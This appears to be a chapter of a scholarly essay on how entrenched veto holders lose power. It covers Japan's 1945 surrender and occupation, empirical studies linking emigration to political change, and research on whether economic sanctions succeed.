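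### 6–17 August 1945

**6 August.** An American atomic bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima.

On 7 August the Japanese learned that President Truman had called the Hiroshima weapon an atomic bomb. In cabinet the army insisted on investigating before accepting this. Navy leaders thought the Americans could not have many more, because Japan's own atomic research had shown how hard it was to make the fissile material. Togo sent his ambassador in Moscow an urgent telegram asking for the Soviet reply.

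On 8 August the emperor told Togo that the war must end soon. Suzuki tried to call a meeting of the six, but some of the military members said they were busy until the next day. That evening in Moscow, the Soviet foreign minister handed the Japanese ambassador a declaration of war.

On 9 August, Soviet forces invaded Manchuria. Tokyo learned of the invasion from a news agency around four in the morning. The six met, and during the meeting they heard that a second bomb had hit Nagasaki. Suzuki, Togo and Yonai would accept the Potsdam terms if the imperial throne survived. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda also insisted that Japan disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals and remain unoccupied. The vote stayed at three to three. Just before midnight the leaders met again, with the emperor present.

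Early on **10 August**, Suzuki asked the emperor to break the deadlock, and the emperor chose the offer with one condition. The cabinet adopted his decision, and Japan sent the offer to the Allies.

The leaders split again on 12–13 August, after the Allied reply placed the emperor under the authority of the occupation commander. Anami asked for a delay, and Suzuki answered that if they waited, the Soviet Union would take Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, as well as Manchuria and Korea.

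On 14 August the emperor called another conference and accepted the reply. Before the news reached Washington, Truman was considering a third atomic bomb, according to a British telegram described in Unredacted (2017). That night a group of Japanese officers murdered the commander of the Imperial Guard, forged orders in his name and searched the palace unsuccessfully for the recording of the emperor's surrender speech.

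**15 August.** Senior commanders refused to join the coup, and it collapsed by morning. Anami killed himself. At noon the radio broadcast the speech.

**17 August.** The emperor issued a separate message to the armed forces, many of whom were still deciding whether to obey.

Anami could have stopped the surrender by resigning. The army would have had to name a successor, and if it had refused, Suzuki's cabinet would have fallen, as Yonai's had. Younger officers urged Anami to resign, but he stayed in the cabinet and signed the surrender decree.

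### What decided the surrender

Hasegawa (2007) makes the most complete case that the Soviet invasion was the main cause of Japan's surrender, in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*. He relies heavily on what the leaders did. After Hiroshima they kept asking Moscow for help, and the six did not meet for three days. After the Soviet attack they debated the Potsdam terms within hours. In *The Winning Weapon?*, Ward Wilson explains that they responded differently because mediation and the great battle in Kyushu could both still have succeeded after Hiroshima, but neither was possible once the Soviet Union was an enemy. The speed of the 9 August meeting is weaker evidence than it looks, since Suzuki had already asked for one.

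Asada Sadao, a Japanese historian whose 1998 article Hasegawa disputes, thinks the bomb was the greater shock because it struck Japan itself and came as a surprise, whereas the army had long expected a Soviet attack on Manchuria. Asada also cites Kido, who said after the war that the bomb alone could have ended it. Hasegawa replies that the army had expected the Soviet attack only in theory. One colonel warned that it might come as early as 10 August, but the officers who set policy overruled him. When the Soviets attacked, the deputy chief of the army staff, Kawabe Torashiro, wrote in his diary that his judgement had been wrong.

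The American military historian Richard Frank separates the decision to surrender from the armed forces' obedience to it. In the National WWII Museum's *To Bear the Unbearable*, he argues that on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, the emperor decided to surrender because of the atomic bomb. Hasegawa accepts that the emperor wanted peace by then, but thinks he still meant to get it through Moscow.

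Frank gives the Soviet Union a large role in the second step. Commanders in China and Southeast Asia, who led between a quarter and a third of all Japanese servicemen, at first said they would not surrender. In his message of 17 August, the emperor told them that Soviet entry made it pointless to go on, and he did not mention the bomb. Hasegawa takes this to mean that Soviet entry was the stronger argument for persuading soldiers to lay down their arms, though he warns against inferring the emperor's own motives from his public messages. Frank's explanation, in the National WWII Museum's second article, is that Soviet troops threatened soldiers on the Asian mainland and atomic bombs did not. By the same reasoning, the broadcast of 15 August, which mentioned a cruel new bomb but not the Soviet Union, is mainly evidence of what the government thought civilians would accept.

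Frank also says the Soviet Union had too few ships to pose much threat to Japan's home islands. But in a passage from his earlier book that Hasegawa quotes, he judged that a Soviet landing on Hokkaido had a very good chance of success. Suzuki took that danger seriously on 13 August.

The political scientist Robert Pape, in *Why Japan Surrendered* (1993), doubts that killing civilians had much effect, since Japan's leaders had already accepted the destruction of dozens of cities. He argues that they gave up when they saw they could not defend the home islands, because the naval blockade had deprived their forces of fuel and equipment and the rapid Soviet advance in Manchuria suggested how badly the army at home might do. He thinks Japan would have surrendered at about the same time without the atomic bombs. Pape's account fits the emperor better than it fits Umezu. Umezu still said on the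 night of 9 August that the plan for Kyushu could work, whereas the emperor told the conference that the army's performance had long failed to match its plans.

Kawabe told American interrogators in 1949 that the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack had come too close together for him to say definitely which mattered more. Toyoda thought the Soviet attack did more to hasten the surrender. Yonai said on 12 August that the bombs and the Soviet attack were "in a way a godsend", because they let the government stop the war without admitting its real fear, unrest at home.

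Hasegawa thinks Soviet entry alone would almost certainly have ended the war before the planned American landing on 1 November, and that the two bombs alone would not have. The first claim is plausible, and the historian Barton Bernstein, whom he cites, also considers it likely. The second is less certain, because the United States expected to have about seven bombs by November and Hasegawa admits he cannot say how Japan would have reacted to them.

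The debate matters more for the morality of the bomb than for the army's veto. After Hiroshima, the Soviet invasion and Nagasaki, the three military members of the council still voted for terms that the Allies would have rejected. Outside force worked by persuading the emperor to override these members and by making enough officers willing to obey him.

### What the occupation changed

Japan's surrender left its constitution unchanged. American troops and their commander, General Douglas MacArthur, dominated the Allied occupation, which had more than 350,000 soldiers in Japan by the end of 1945. Within months, the occupation abolished the Japanese army and navy and their ministries. A purge then barred roughly 200,000 people from public life, about four-fifths of them former military men.

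MacArthur did not trust the Japanese cabinet to write a new constitution. When its committee proposed only modest changes in early 1946, his staff wrote a draft in about a week. They told the cabinet that accepting it would help protect the emperor, whom some of the Allies wanted to put on trial. The procedure that followed was legal, although Japan consented under military occupation. The emperor submitted the new text to the Diet, as Article 73 of the old constitution required, and the lower house passed it in August by 421 votes to 8.

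The new constitution took effect on 3 May 1947. Sovereignty passed from the emperor to the people, Article 9 renounced war, and the prime minister now needed the support of the Diet. Article 66 required all ministers to be civilians. Japan had no armed forces at the time, but the Far Eastern Commission, a body of Allied governments, insisted on this clause because it worried that the Diet's changes to the wording of Article 9 might one day allow an army for self-defence. Japan did set up a national police reserve in 1950 and new armed forces in 1954, but a civilian minister controlled them and they could not bring down a cabinet.

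Land reform gave millions of people a reason to support the new order. In the 1930s rural poverty had angered many young officers, whose soldiers often came from tenant families. The government now bought land from landlords and sold it cheaply to the tenants. Inflation soon made the payments to landlords almost worthless. Tenancy fell from about 46% of farmland to about 10%. Japanese agricultural officials had wanted a reform like this for years, but landlords had blocked it.

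MacArthur governed through the existing ministries because he had few officials who spoke Japanese. The purge removed very few civil servants. Olson's claim that occupation removes entrenched groups therefore fits the army and the landlords much better than it fits the bureaucracy, which gained power when its main rival disappeared.

MacArthur also kept the emperor on the throne, without his old powers. In January 1946 he warned Washington that trying the emperor as a war criminal might require a million troops. That estimate may have been exaggerated, but the emperor's cooperation had already helped to disarm several million soldiers with little fighting. Keeping him also had a moral drawback, since the man in whose name Japan had fought never had to answer for the war.

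### The cost, and what made it possible

The Japanese government puts Japan's war dead at about 3.1 million, some 800,000 of them civilians. Estimates for China usually range from 10 to 20 million. The Moscow Times (2010) gives 140,000 deaths for Hiroshima and 80,000 for Nagasaki, although estimates vary. According to Hasegawa, conventional raids killed more than 10,000 people in the eleven days between the Potsdam Declaration and the Hiroshima bomb. Most of these people died because of Japan's war of conquest. The Allies did not fight to change a rule about army ministers, but outsiders were able to change it only after all these deaths.

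The coalition against Japan was far stronger than Japan. In 1941 the American economy alone was about five times as large as Japan's, and by August 1945 Japan had no allies and was also fighting Britain, China and the Soviet Union. A coalition only as strong as Japan might have settled for a compromise.

Japan could not retaliate with nuclear weapons because its atomic programme had never produced a bomb. If the generals had had even a few deliverable bombs, they would have had a much better argument for holding out, and the Allies would have had to consider whether occupying Japan was worth losing a fleet or a city.

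The victors were also willing to stay, and did so until April 1952. Frank notes that Kido's peace plan of June 1945 resembled the Treaty of Versailles. Japan would have given up its conquests and disarmed for a time, but no foreign troops would have landed. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda demanded similar conditions in August. If the Allies had agreed, the army would have supervised its own disarmament under a constitution that still put it beyond the cabinet's control. A later government that wanted an army again would probably have had to ask the generals for a minister.

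## Quantitative studies of emigration and competition among jurisdictions

Japan's army lost its veto only once, so historians can still disagree about which cause mattered most. Emigration offers many more cases, since people have left thousands of towns and dozens of autocracies, and researchers can compare places that lost many people with places that lost few. But these studies rarely observe an entrenched veto holder losing its veto. Most measure things that may come before that, such as union membership, votes, protest and crime.

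### Why a plain correlation misleads

Comparing countries' emigration rates and democracy scores can hide the benefits of emigration. Suppose a country scores 30 out of 100 for democracy and 10% of its people have emigrated, while its neighbour scores 50 and has lost 2%. People may have left the first country because its government was bad, and their departure may have raised its score from 20, but emigration would still look harmful in this comparison. The opposite error is also possible. A famine might drive some people abroad and turn the rest against the government, so that emigration looks like the cause of a revolt that hunger would have produced anyway.

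Researchers can get round this with a natural experiment, in which something pushed people out of some places more than others for reasons unrelated to local politics. They estimate how much emigration the push caused, then test whether politics changed more where that emigration was greater. The method works only if the push affected politics solely through emigration, which nobody can fully prove.

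### Sweden and the frosts of the 1860s

About 1.3 million Swedes, a quarter of the population, emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States. *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz, 2018) studies the roughly 2,400 municipalities they came from. Frosts ruined harvests between 1864 and 1867 and set off the first wave. Later emigrants followed their relatives, who often paid for their tickets.

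Karadja and Prawitz used the combination of frost and closeness to Gothenburg or Malmö, the two ports that handled more than 95% of emigrants, and controlled for each factor separately. Frost alone would make a poor natural experiment, because a ruined harvest can change local politics directly. A farmer near Gothenburg and one far inland might lose the same crop, but the first could leave more cheaply. As a check, Karadja and Prawitz looked at frosts outside the growing season, which had no such effect.

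They estimate that:

- doubling a municipality's emigration raised membership of the unions and the Social Democratic Party by 2.3 percentage points, enough to move an average municipality to about the top tenth;
- 10% more emigration raised participation in the general strike of 1909 by 0.32 points, and the left's share of the vote in 1911–21 by 1.2 points;
- doubling emigration raised local welfare spending in 1919 by about 40% of the average, and made a small municipality 4.7 points more likely to choose an elected council over town meetings, which the local elite could dominate more easily.

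In 1918, before local democracy, a rich resident's vote could count for up to 40 times as much as a poorer one's. Even then, the people who controlled the budget spent more where more of their neighbours had left. Of the Swedish results, this comes closest to a veto holder making a concession.

Karadja and Prawitz think the chance to emigrate made workers bolder. Employers could fire, evict and blacklist union members, but workers with relatives in America could leave. American ideas seem to have mattered less. Emigration did not increase membership of free churches or temperance lodges, although both movements had strong American roots. The simple correlation between emigration and union membership was less than half as large as the estimate based on the frosts, which makes sense if people were most eager to leave the places where landlords were strongest.

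Pettersson-Lidbom (2020) disputes these results in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, a comment with the same title as the original study, saying that about 30% of Swedish emigrants are missing from the data. Random gaps would do little harm, but gaps that varied with frost or distance from a port could distort the estimates. Karadja and Prawitz (2020), in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"*, answer that his own test contradicts this explanation and that his preferred controls remove much of the variation the method needs. According to Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022), his published comment still finds that the results do not hold with better controls, a better measure of emigration or a sounder calculation of the statistical uncertainty.

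The dispute is still open, so the Swedish estimates deserve less weight than their careful design would otherwise justify. Even if they are right, they only measure differences between municipalities. National suffrage reform reached every municipality, so comparing them cannot show whether emigration helped bring it about.

### Emigration and democracy across countries

Docquier, Lodigiani and colleagues (2014), in *Emigration and democracy*, compared up to 99 developing countries. They predicted each country's emigration from factors such as its population, distance from rich countries and whether it shared a language with them. Using this prediction, they estimate that if another 10% of a country's people lived abroad, its score on standard democracy indices would eventually be 12 to 15 points higher on a scale of 100. For political rights, they find a gain of about 4 points in the first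 five years, with most of the rest taking another two decades.

Distance from western Europe and the United States can affect a country's politics through channels other than emigration, such as trade or pressure from democratic neighbours. When Docquier and colleagues allow for differences between world regions, their estimate for political rights falls from 16 points to 10. Their estimate for the Polity 2 index, which they describe as closer to a measure of formal rules, is no longer statistically significant. They also find no clear effect on Polity 2 when they follow countries over time. Emigration may therefore make a country's government less restrictive in practice without changing its constitution, which is usually the source of an entrenched veto.

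### Votes in Moldova

Docquier and colleagues counted only emigrants living in 20 rich countries, nearly all of them democracies. Moldova's emigrants went both west and east, which makes it possible to test whether the destination matters. A financial crisis in Russia in 1998 cut Moldova's output by about a third, and by 2009 more than 300,000 of Moldova's 3.6 million people had left. About 40% of emigrants went to western Europe, and the rest went to Russia and other countries in the east. Later emigrants followed the first ones, so similar villages often had emigrants in different places.

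*The Effect of Labor Migration on the Diffusion of Democracy* (Barsbai, Rapoport and colleagues, 2017) used these differences to explain how votes for the governing Communist Party changed between 1998 and 2009. The party's 2009 vote share was about 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 1% of a community that had emigrated to the West by 2004. The difference was 1.3 points for emigration to full democracies, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

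The people who went west were probably more liberal than average, so their departure should have raised the Communist share. Barsbai and colleagues found the opposite and conclude that those who stayed must have changed their minds. A few years after emigration began, voting patterns were similar regardless of where emigrants had gone. The effect became pronounced only in 2009, after a steep rise in international phone calls to Moldova. This timing fits the idea that emigrants passed on what they had seen, but it does not rule out some later influence that happened to reach the same villages.

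The Communists won office in an election and lost it in another in July 2009, so they were not entrenched in the way that the East German party was. Losing 0.6 points in an election would not threaten a ruler who can ignore the result.

### Money from abroad

Emigrants also send money home, which can affect politics even where elections are unfair. In *Remittances and Democratization* (2015), Abel Escribà-Folch, Covadonga Meseguer and Joseph Wright found that remittances made democratic transitions more likely in dictatorships run by a party. Such parties often buy support with jobs and handouts, which families need less when they receive money from abroad. Their *Remittances and Protest in Dictatorships* (2018) combined a cross-country measure of protest with surveys in eight undemocratic African countries. People who received remittances were more likely to protest, but only in areas that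 leaned towards the opposition, which suggests that the money helped people act on grievances they already had.

Faisal Ahmed reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income* (2012), which covered 97 countries from 1975 to 2004. In the more autocratic ones, foreign aid and remittances together made governments less likely to fall. Ahmed argues that a government can spend less on households whose relatives already support them and use the savings to reward its allies. Part of the disagreement may come from his combining the two kinds of income, since aid usually goes through the government and remittances do not. Dictatorships also differ in how much they depend on handouts, so a military government that has never bought votes loses little when votes become harder to buy.

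### The emigrants of 1848

More than a million Germans emigrated to the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848. *Exit and Voice*, a study of Germany from 1848 to 1933, links their departure to the rise of the Nazi Party. Places where emigration was one standard deviation higher between 1848 and 1854 later had a Nazi vote share 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher. If the standard deviation of the Nazi vote share were 10 percentage points, that would be a difference of 1 to 3 points.

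Economic hardship, rather than politics, drove the earlier and later waves of emigration, and the study finds no comparable effect for them. This makes it less likely that the result simply reflects poverty. The study suggests that the loss of liberal newspapers and the changing membership of local clubs carried the effect forward. But this causal chain spans eighty years, a world war and a great inflation. Religion was also a far stronger predictor of Nazi support, since Catholic districts mostly voted for other parties.

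The German and Swedish findings can be reconciled by looking at who left. Most Swedes left to find work, and the neighbours who stayed could threaten to follow. The German emigrants of 1848 included editors, organisers and elected politicians who had just lost a revolution, and their towns could not easily replace them. Massimo Anelli and Giovanni Peri (2017) found a similar pattern on a smaller scale in Italy, where emigration after the 2008 financial crisis slowed political change.

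### Rulers choose who may leave

*A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025) reports that 79% of autocracies restrict their citizens' foreign travel in some way, compared with 4% of democracies.

In *Restraining the Huddled Masses* (2020), political scientists Michael Miller and Margaret Peters examined how autocrats set emigration policy. They used half a century of data on migration between pairs of countries to estimate how many people would leave each autocracy and where they would go, given its geography and economy. Autocracies whose emigrants were likely to go to democracies were more likely to democratise, and their rulers restricted emigration more. Autocracies that people left mainly for economic reasons lasted longer and restricted emigration less.

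Their finding implies a selection effect in every other study of emigration. Rulers try hardest to prevent the departures that would endanger them most, so researchers see fewer of those departures. Studies of actual emigration may therefore underestimate the effect that free emigration would have on a closed regime.

In late 1983 East Germany slightly eased its restrictions on emigration by allowing people with relatives abroad to apply to leave. The government was close to bankruptcy, and West Germany had made easier travel and emigration a condition of two loans of a billion marks each. The Soviet Union, which wanted a disarmament agreement with the West, was also pressing for concessions. First-time applications to leave rose from an average of about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984. Over two years, about 65,200 more people left than usual.

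*A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* tests whether the departures rid the government of troublemakers, as it had hoped, by comparing crime before and after 1984 in counties with above-median and below-median emigration. At first the policy seems to have worked. In 1985, attempts to cross the border illegally were about 15% lower in the high-emigration counties than the earlier pattern would suggest, and other political crimes were about 13% lower. From 1987 the pattern reversed, and over the whole period after the wave, border crimes rose by more than 200% in the high-emigration counties relative to the others, and petitions about exit visas rose by 51%.

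The study's explanation is that people who had left could help relatives follow, and that those who stayed had learned that defying the state was a good way to get a visa. An internal government report estimated that each permitted exit usually produced one or two new applicants.

The government chose who left, so the high-emigration counties were not a random sample. But border crime and petitions had followed similar trends in high- and low-emigration counties before 1984, and the results hold after controlling for factors such as university towns, West German television and earlier support for the ruling party. Tougher policing is also an unlikely explanation, because more people were getting across the border. The study's finding that ordinary crime fell by about 9% is weaker, since it disappears when crime is measured per head.

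Emigration worked as a safety valve for East Germany for two or three years, but by 1989 many more East Germans were ready to leave than there would otherwise have been.

### Did Europe's rival states restrain their rulers?

For several centuries, a European who fell out with one ruler could often move to another's territory. The historian Eric Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that the resulting competition restrained rulers and helped Europe grow rich, while China's emperors had no such rivals nearby. Tiebout's model describes the same kind of competition among towns.

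Competition helped the people who moved. Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685 and forbade ordinary Protestants to leave. Perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 left anyway, and the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia offered them land and tax relief. The economist Erik Hornung (2014) found that more than a century later, in 1802, Prussian textile workshops were more productive in towns that had taken in more of these refugees. France lost skilled workers to its rivals, as the theory predicts, but it did not give Protestants legal status again until 1787.

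*Princes and Merchants* (1993), by the economists J. Bradford De Long and Andrei Shleifer, compares city growth in western European regions between 1000 and 1800. A region under an absolutist prince lost about 100,000 city dwellers a century relative to a region without one. Many princes tolerated such losses for a long time, which suggests that competition did not discipline rulers quickly. They probably preferred a smaller economy that they could tax at will to a larger one they had to share.

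War between rival states can strengthen a ruler as easily as restrain one. *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe* (Karaman and Pamuk 2013) studies the tax revenues of early modern European states. It finds that under the pressure of war, representative governments were better at building a strong state in commercial, urban economies, and authoritarian governments in rural ones. Military rivalry thus favoured parliaments in the Netherlands and England and autocracy farther east. It also destroyed most of the competing states. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

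Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng argue in *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018) that a unified China could tax its people more lightly than Europe's states because it had fewer neighbours to defend itself against. But unity also meant that a single invasion could bring down the whole empire.

The claim that political fragmentation restrained rulers is only partly right. Fragmentation made it hard for any ruler to suppress an idea or a trade everywhere, since exiles could continue their work in a neighboring state. It put less pressure on a ruler whose subjects could not move, and in most of Europe the great majority of subjects were peasants.

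### After the Black Death

The plague of 1347–51 killed at least a third of Europe's people, and perhaps half. This made peasants scarce, and any lord with empty farms had a reason to take in those who had fled other lords.

English employers tried to prevent this from raising wages. The Ordinance of Labourers of 1349 and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 limited pay to its pre-plague level and required people without other means to accept work. The courts fined thousands of offenders, but lords and farmers kept bidding against one another, and by the middle of the 15th century the real wages of building workers had roughly doubled. The leaders of the 1381 revolt demanded an end to serfdom, and the revolt failed. Yet by 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared without anyone abolishing it, as lords who wanted to keep their tenants gradually accepted money rents and gave up their other claims.

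Farther east, the law moved in the opposite direction. A Polish statute of 1496 let only one peasant leave each village per year, and another in 1520 required at least one day of unpaid labour a week. In 1497 Russia restricted peasants' departures to two weeks each autumn, and in 1649 it removed the time limit on recovering runaways.

The historian Robert Brenner used this contrast in 1976 to attack the view that population explains social change. He argued that if the same shock freed peasants in the west and bound them in the east, the balance of power between the classes must have decided the outcome. In his account, western villages had long experience of acting together against their lords, while peasant communities were weaker east of the Elbe, where lords had organised settlement more recently. M. M. Postan and John Hatcher replied that Brenner had caricatured them, since they had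 never claimed that population alone explained social change. Heide Wunder disputed his picture of the east, where she found village communities far from helpless.

Timing is a problem for every side of this debate, because eastern serfdom tightened mostly from the late 15th century, more than a hundred years after the plague. By then western cities were buying eastern grain, which gave eastern lords another reason to want unpaid labour. The Black Death may therefore have had less to do with the eastern outcome than the usual comparison implies.

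The earlier worked example helps explain how labour scarcity could push the holder towards either conceding or locking people in. There the holder lost 1.5 for each 1% of its people who left. Suppose that labour becomes scarce and it now loses 3 for each 1%. It will concede once about 13% have left, instead of 27%. But sealing the border becomes worthwhile once it expects just over 3% to leave, instead of 7%. Scarcity therefore makes the holder more willing to concede and even more willing to lock people in. It will concede only if it would lose more by locking them in than by reforming, or if it cannot lock them in. English lords were in roughly this position, because each gained from hiring the others' runaways.

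Statistical studies suggest that a shortage of people can lead to either more inclusive institutions or more coercion. In *Pandemics and Political Development* (2021), Daniel Gingerich and Jan Vogler compared areas of German-speaking central Europe. Areas where the plague killed more people were more likely to develop inclusive local institutions and a more equal distribution of land, and the Nazis won fewer votes there in 1930 and July 1932. However, records of medieval deaths are patchy, and the plague travelled along trade routes, so the worst-hit areas may have differed from the others before it arrived. In *Was Domar Right?* (2017), Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie studied more than 11,000 villages in Bohemia in 1757, when serfdom was already in force, and found that lords extracted more forced labour where workers were scarcer.

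Some lords could keep their peasants from leaving because the state helped them. A lord acting alone could not fetch a runaway from a neighbour's estate. Peters, who also co-wrote the study of autocrats' emigration policies, argues in *Government Finance and Imposition of Serfdom after the Black Death* that monarchs generally had no interest in serfdom. They granted it where they had few other sources of money and depended on the nobility to finance the state. England's kings, by contrast, had been taxing wool exports since 1275.

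## Cross-country studies of sanctions, war and economic shocks

A ruler's sources of income also matter when foreign governments impose sanctions, which work mainly by cutting off trade, loans and aid. Governments have imposed sanctions well over a thousand times since 1950, but researchers' estimates of how often they work range from under 5% to about half, mostly because researchers disagree about what counts as a success.

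### The 34% figure

The best-known estimate of how often sanctions succeed is 34%, from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007). Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues studied 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. They scored each case out of 4 for how far the country imposing the sanctions (the sender) got what it wanted, and out of 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A case just qualifies if the sender got part of what it wanted (3) with substantial help from sanctions (3). If sanctions contributed little (2), even a complete victory (4) scores 8 and counts as a failure.

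A single judgement can therefore decide whether a case counts as a success. South Africa, the most famous success, scores 4 for the end of apartheid and 3 for the contribution of sanctions, which multiply to 12. Levy thinks sanctions had very little to do with it and would presumably give their contribution a 2 at most, which would lower the total to 8 or less and make the case a failure.

The success rate depends heavily on what the sender wanted:

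| Goal of the sanctions | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Change of regime, or democracy | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |

The table adds up to 204 because some cases had several goals or phases.

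Sanctions against an entrenched veto holder mostly belong in the second row. Within that row, sanctions succeeded 78% of the time against democracies and 23% of the time against autocracies, so they worked more often against governments that voters could already remove. They also succeeded more often against friends of the sanctioning country (46%) than against its enemies (15%), perhaps because friends had more trade and aid to lose.

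Hufbauer and colleagues explain these differences with reasoning similar to that in the worked example. A target gives way when it would lose more by defying the sender than by complying. A dictator who would lose his fortune and perhaps his life by complying has almost no reason to do so, however poor his country becomes. In such cases, they argue, sanctions can help only by making it easier for someone else in the country to take power.

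### Pape's recount

Robert Pape, whose explanation of Japan's surrender also gave little credit to economic or civilian suffering, checked an earlier edition of the same list. It claimed 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, accepted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions, and if nothing else explained the concession better. He sorted the 40 cases as follows:

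- In 18, force decided the outcome, through military defeat, the threat of it, or a coup or assassination with foreign backing.
- In 8, the target made no meaningful concession.
- 6 were trade disputes, for instance over compensation for property that a government had seized.
- 3 were impossible to decide.
- 5 were real successes.

Five cases out of 115 is just over 4%. Pape also thought that 30 of the cases did not belong on the list or appeared on it twice, and without them the rate is about 6%.

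Most of the surviving successes were small. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933, Canada agreed not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, El Salvador agreed to keep three murderers in jail, and South Korea cancelled a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. In the largest, Nepal's king gave up power to a democratic government in 1990, thirteen months after India had partly closed the border because Nepal was buying weapons from China. The king did lose his veto, but India had wanted a say in Nepal's defence policy, and Pape notes that nobody knows whether the sanctions influenced the opposition's decision to call the strikes that brought down the old system.

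Pape examined 11 cases in which a country imposing sanctions had supposedly destabilised a government, and none passed his test. He attributed nine of them to force, including five coups that the United States had sponsored.

Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the list's original compilers, replied in 1998 that Pape wanted to know whether sanctions can replace force, while she and her colleagues had asked whether they help. The recount matters less to the question of whether outsiders can dislodge a veto holder at all. In most of the 18 cases that Pape moved to the "force" column, outsiders still got their way, though they needed soldiers, guerrillas or conspirators to do it.

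Pape's other argument is harder to answer. If sanctions worked by causing economic pain, the most painful ones should have succeeded most often, but he found no significant relationship between economic damage and success. The evidence on severe sanctions is thin, though, because only eight of the 85 cases he accepted had cost the target 4.6% or more of its national output. Iraq in the 1990s lost about 48% of its output for more than five years, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power, although Hufbauer and colleagues credit those sanctions with preventing him from rebuilding his weapons of mass destruction.

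### The Global Sanctions Data Base

The most comprehensive list of sanctions today is the Global Sanctions Data Base. Its latest version has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*). In an earlier version, senders at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals and fully achieved about 35%, according to The New York Times (2022).

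These figures look much better than Pape's because the compilers rely on public documents and official statements from the senders. A government tired of its own sanctions may prefer to announce that they have worked. The compilers also score whether the sender reached its goal, but not how much the sanctions helped. Sabatini and Isard (2025) were still calling on governments to develop a measure of success.

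Another difficulty is that many sanctions have not ended. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, count 455 cases in which the sender wanted to defend human rights. About 40% ended in full or partial success, 15% in failure and 5% in a negotiated settlement, and 40% are still in force. The success rate is therefore 40% of all cases, or about two-thirds of those that have ended. The lower figure is fairer for a veto holder who has survived sanctions for decades, as the governments of Cuba and North Korea have.

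Sanctions meant to destabilise a government failed more often than they succeeded. This aim accounted for over a fifth of stated goals in the 1950s and almost none in recent decades, although a demand for free elections can threaten a dictator just as much.

Felbermayr and colleagues also report an analysis of why sanctions end. Targets were more likely to comply if they were democratic, politically volatile and relatively equal, and less likely if the sender wanted regime change. The result for equality contradicts Pape's suggestion that sanctions might work better against very unequal societies, because their rulers cannot pass the cost on to people who already have nothing. He thought this might explain the outcome in South Africa.

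The case of Russia shows how much the effect of sanctions depends on which countries join them. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, Europe and their allies imposed the most comprehensive sanctions ever placed on a major economy. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that Russia's trade with these countries fell by about 24% relative to its trade with countries that had not imposed sanctions. Meanwhile, it became cheaper for Russia to trade with China, India and Turkey. China and India took 26% of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75% in early 2023. The UN Security Council could oblige every country to take part, but Russia has a veto there. It has also used that veto to protect others, for example by blocking an extension of UN sanctions on Mali.

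### Threats that never appear on the list

A selection effect distorts all these success rates. Suppose a large country threatens 100 governments with sanctions unless they meet its demands. Sixty of them are weak and give in at once. The other 40 refuse, so the large country imposes sanctions, and four of those governments eventually give in. The success rate among the sanctions imposed is 10%, although the large country got what it wanted from 64 of the 100 governments.

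The Global Sanctions Data Base does not record threats. The New York Times reported that another database, which includes threats and runs to 2005, shows a higher success rate when they are counted. Felbermayr and colleagues think they can see the effect of threats in their own data. Since the 1990s, large countries have been more likely to sanction countries much smaller than themselves. Before the 1970s they were slightly less likely to do so, perhaps because small countries usually gave in to the threat. As world trade opened up, small countries found more ways around sanctions, and large ones had to carry out their threats more often.

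This supports sanctions in general more than their use against an entrenched veto holder. Governments that give way to a threat alone are usually being asked for something they can do without. A ruler asked to give up power is more like the stubborn 40, so the discouraging 10% may be the better guide in his case.

There may also be an opposite bias, because the more secure a ruler is, the less likely he is to appear in any of these data. Suppose another 50 governments are so secure that nobody threatens them. If all of them would have refused, the large country could have got its way with only 64 governments out of 150, or 43%.

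### Leaders who lose office under sanctions

Some researchers avoid having to judge whether sanctions succeeded by asking only whether leaders under sanctions lose office sooner. Nikolay Marinov, in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?* (2005), compared the same countries in years with and without sanctions and found that sanctions raised a leader's yearly risk of losing office by roughly a quarter, for example from 20% to about 25%. Comparing each country with itself removes the effect of lasting differences between countries. It does not fully account for the possibility that foreign governments impose sanctions just when a leader is already in trouble, after a coup or a stolen election.

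The effect of sanctions also varies widely between dictatorships. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright studied sanctions on autocracies from 1960 to 1997 in *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010). Sanctions made personal dictators, who rule through a circle of followers, more likely to fall, including by coup, but had little effect on leaders in single-party and military regimes. Escribà-Folch and Wright argue that personal dictators buy loyalty with money from foreign aid and taxes on trade, which sanctions cut off, while party and military regimes can raise other taxes and spend more on repression and on keeping supporters happy.

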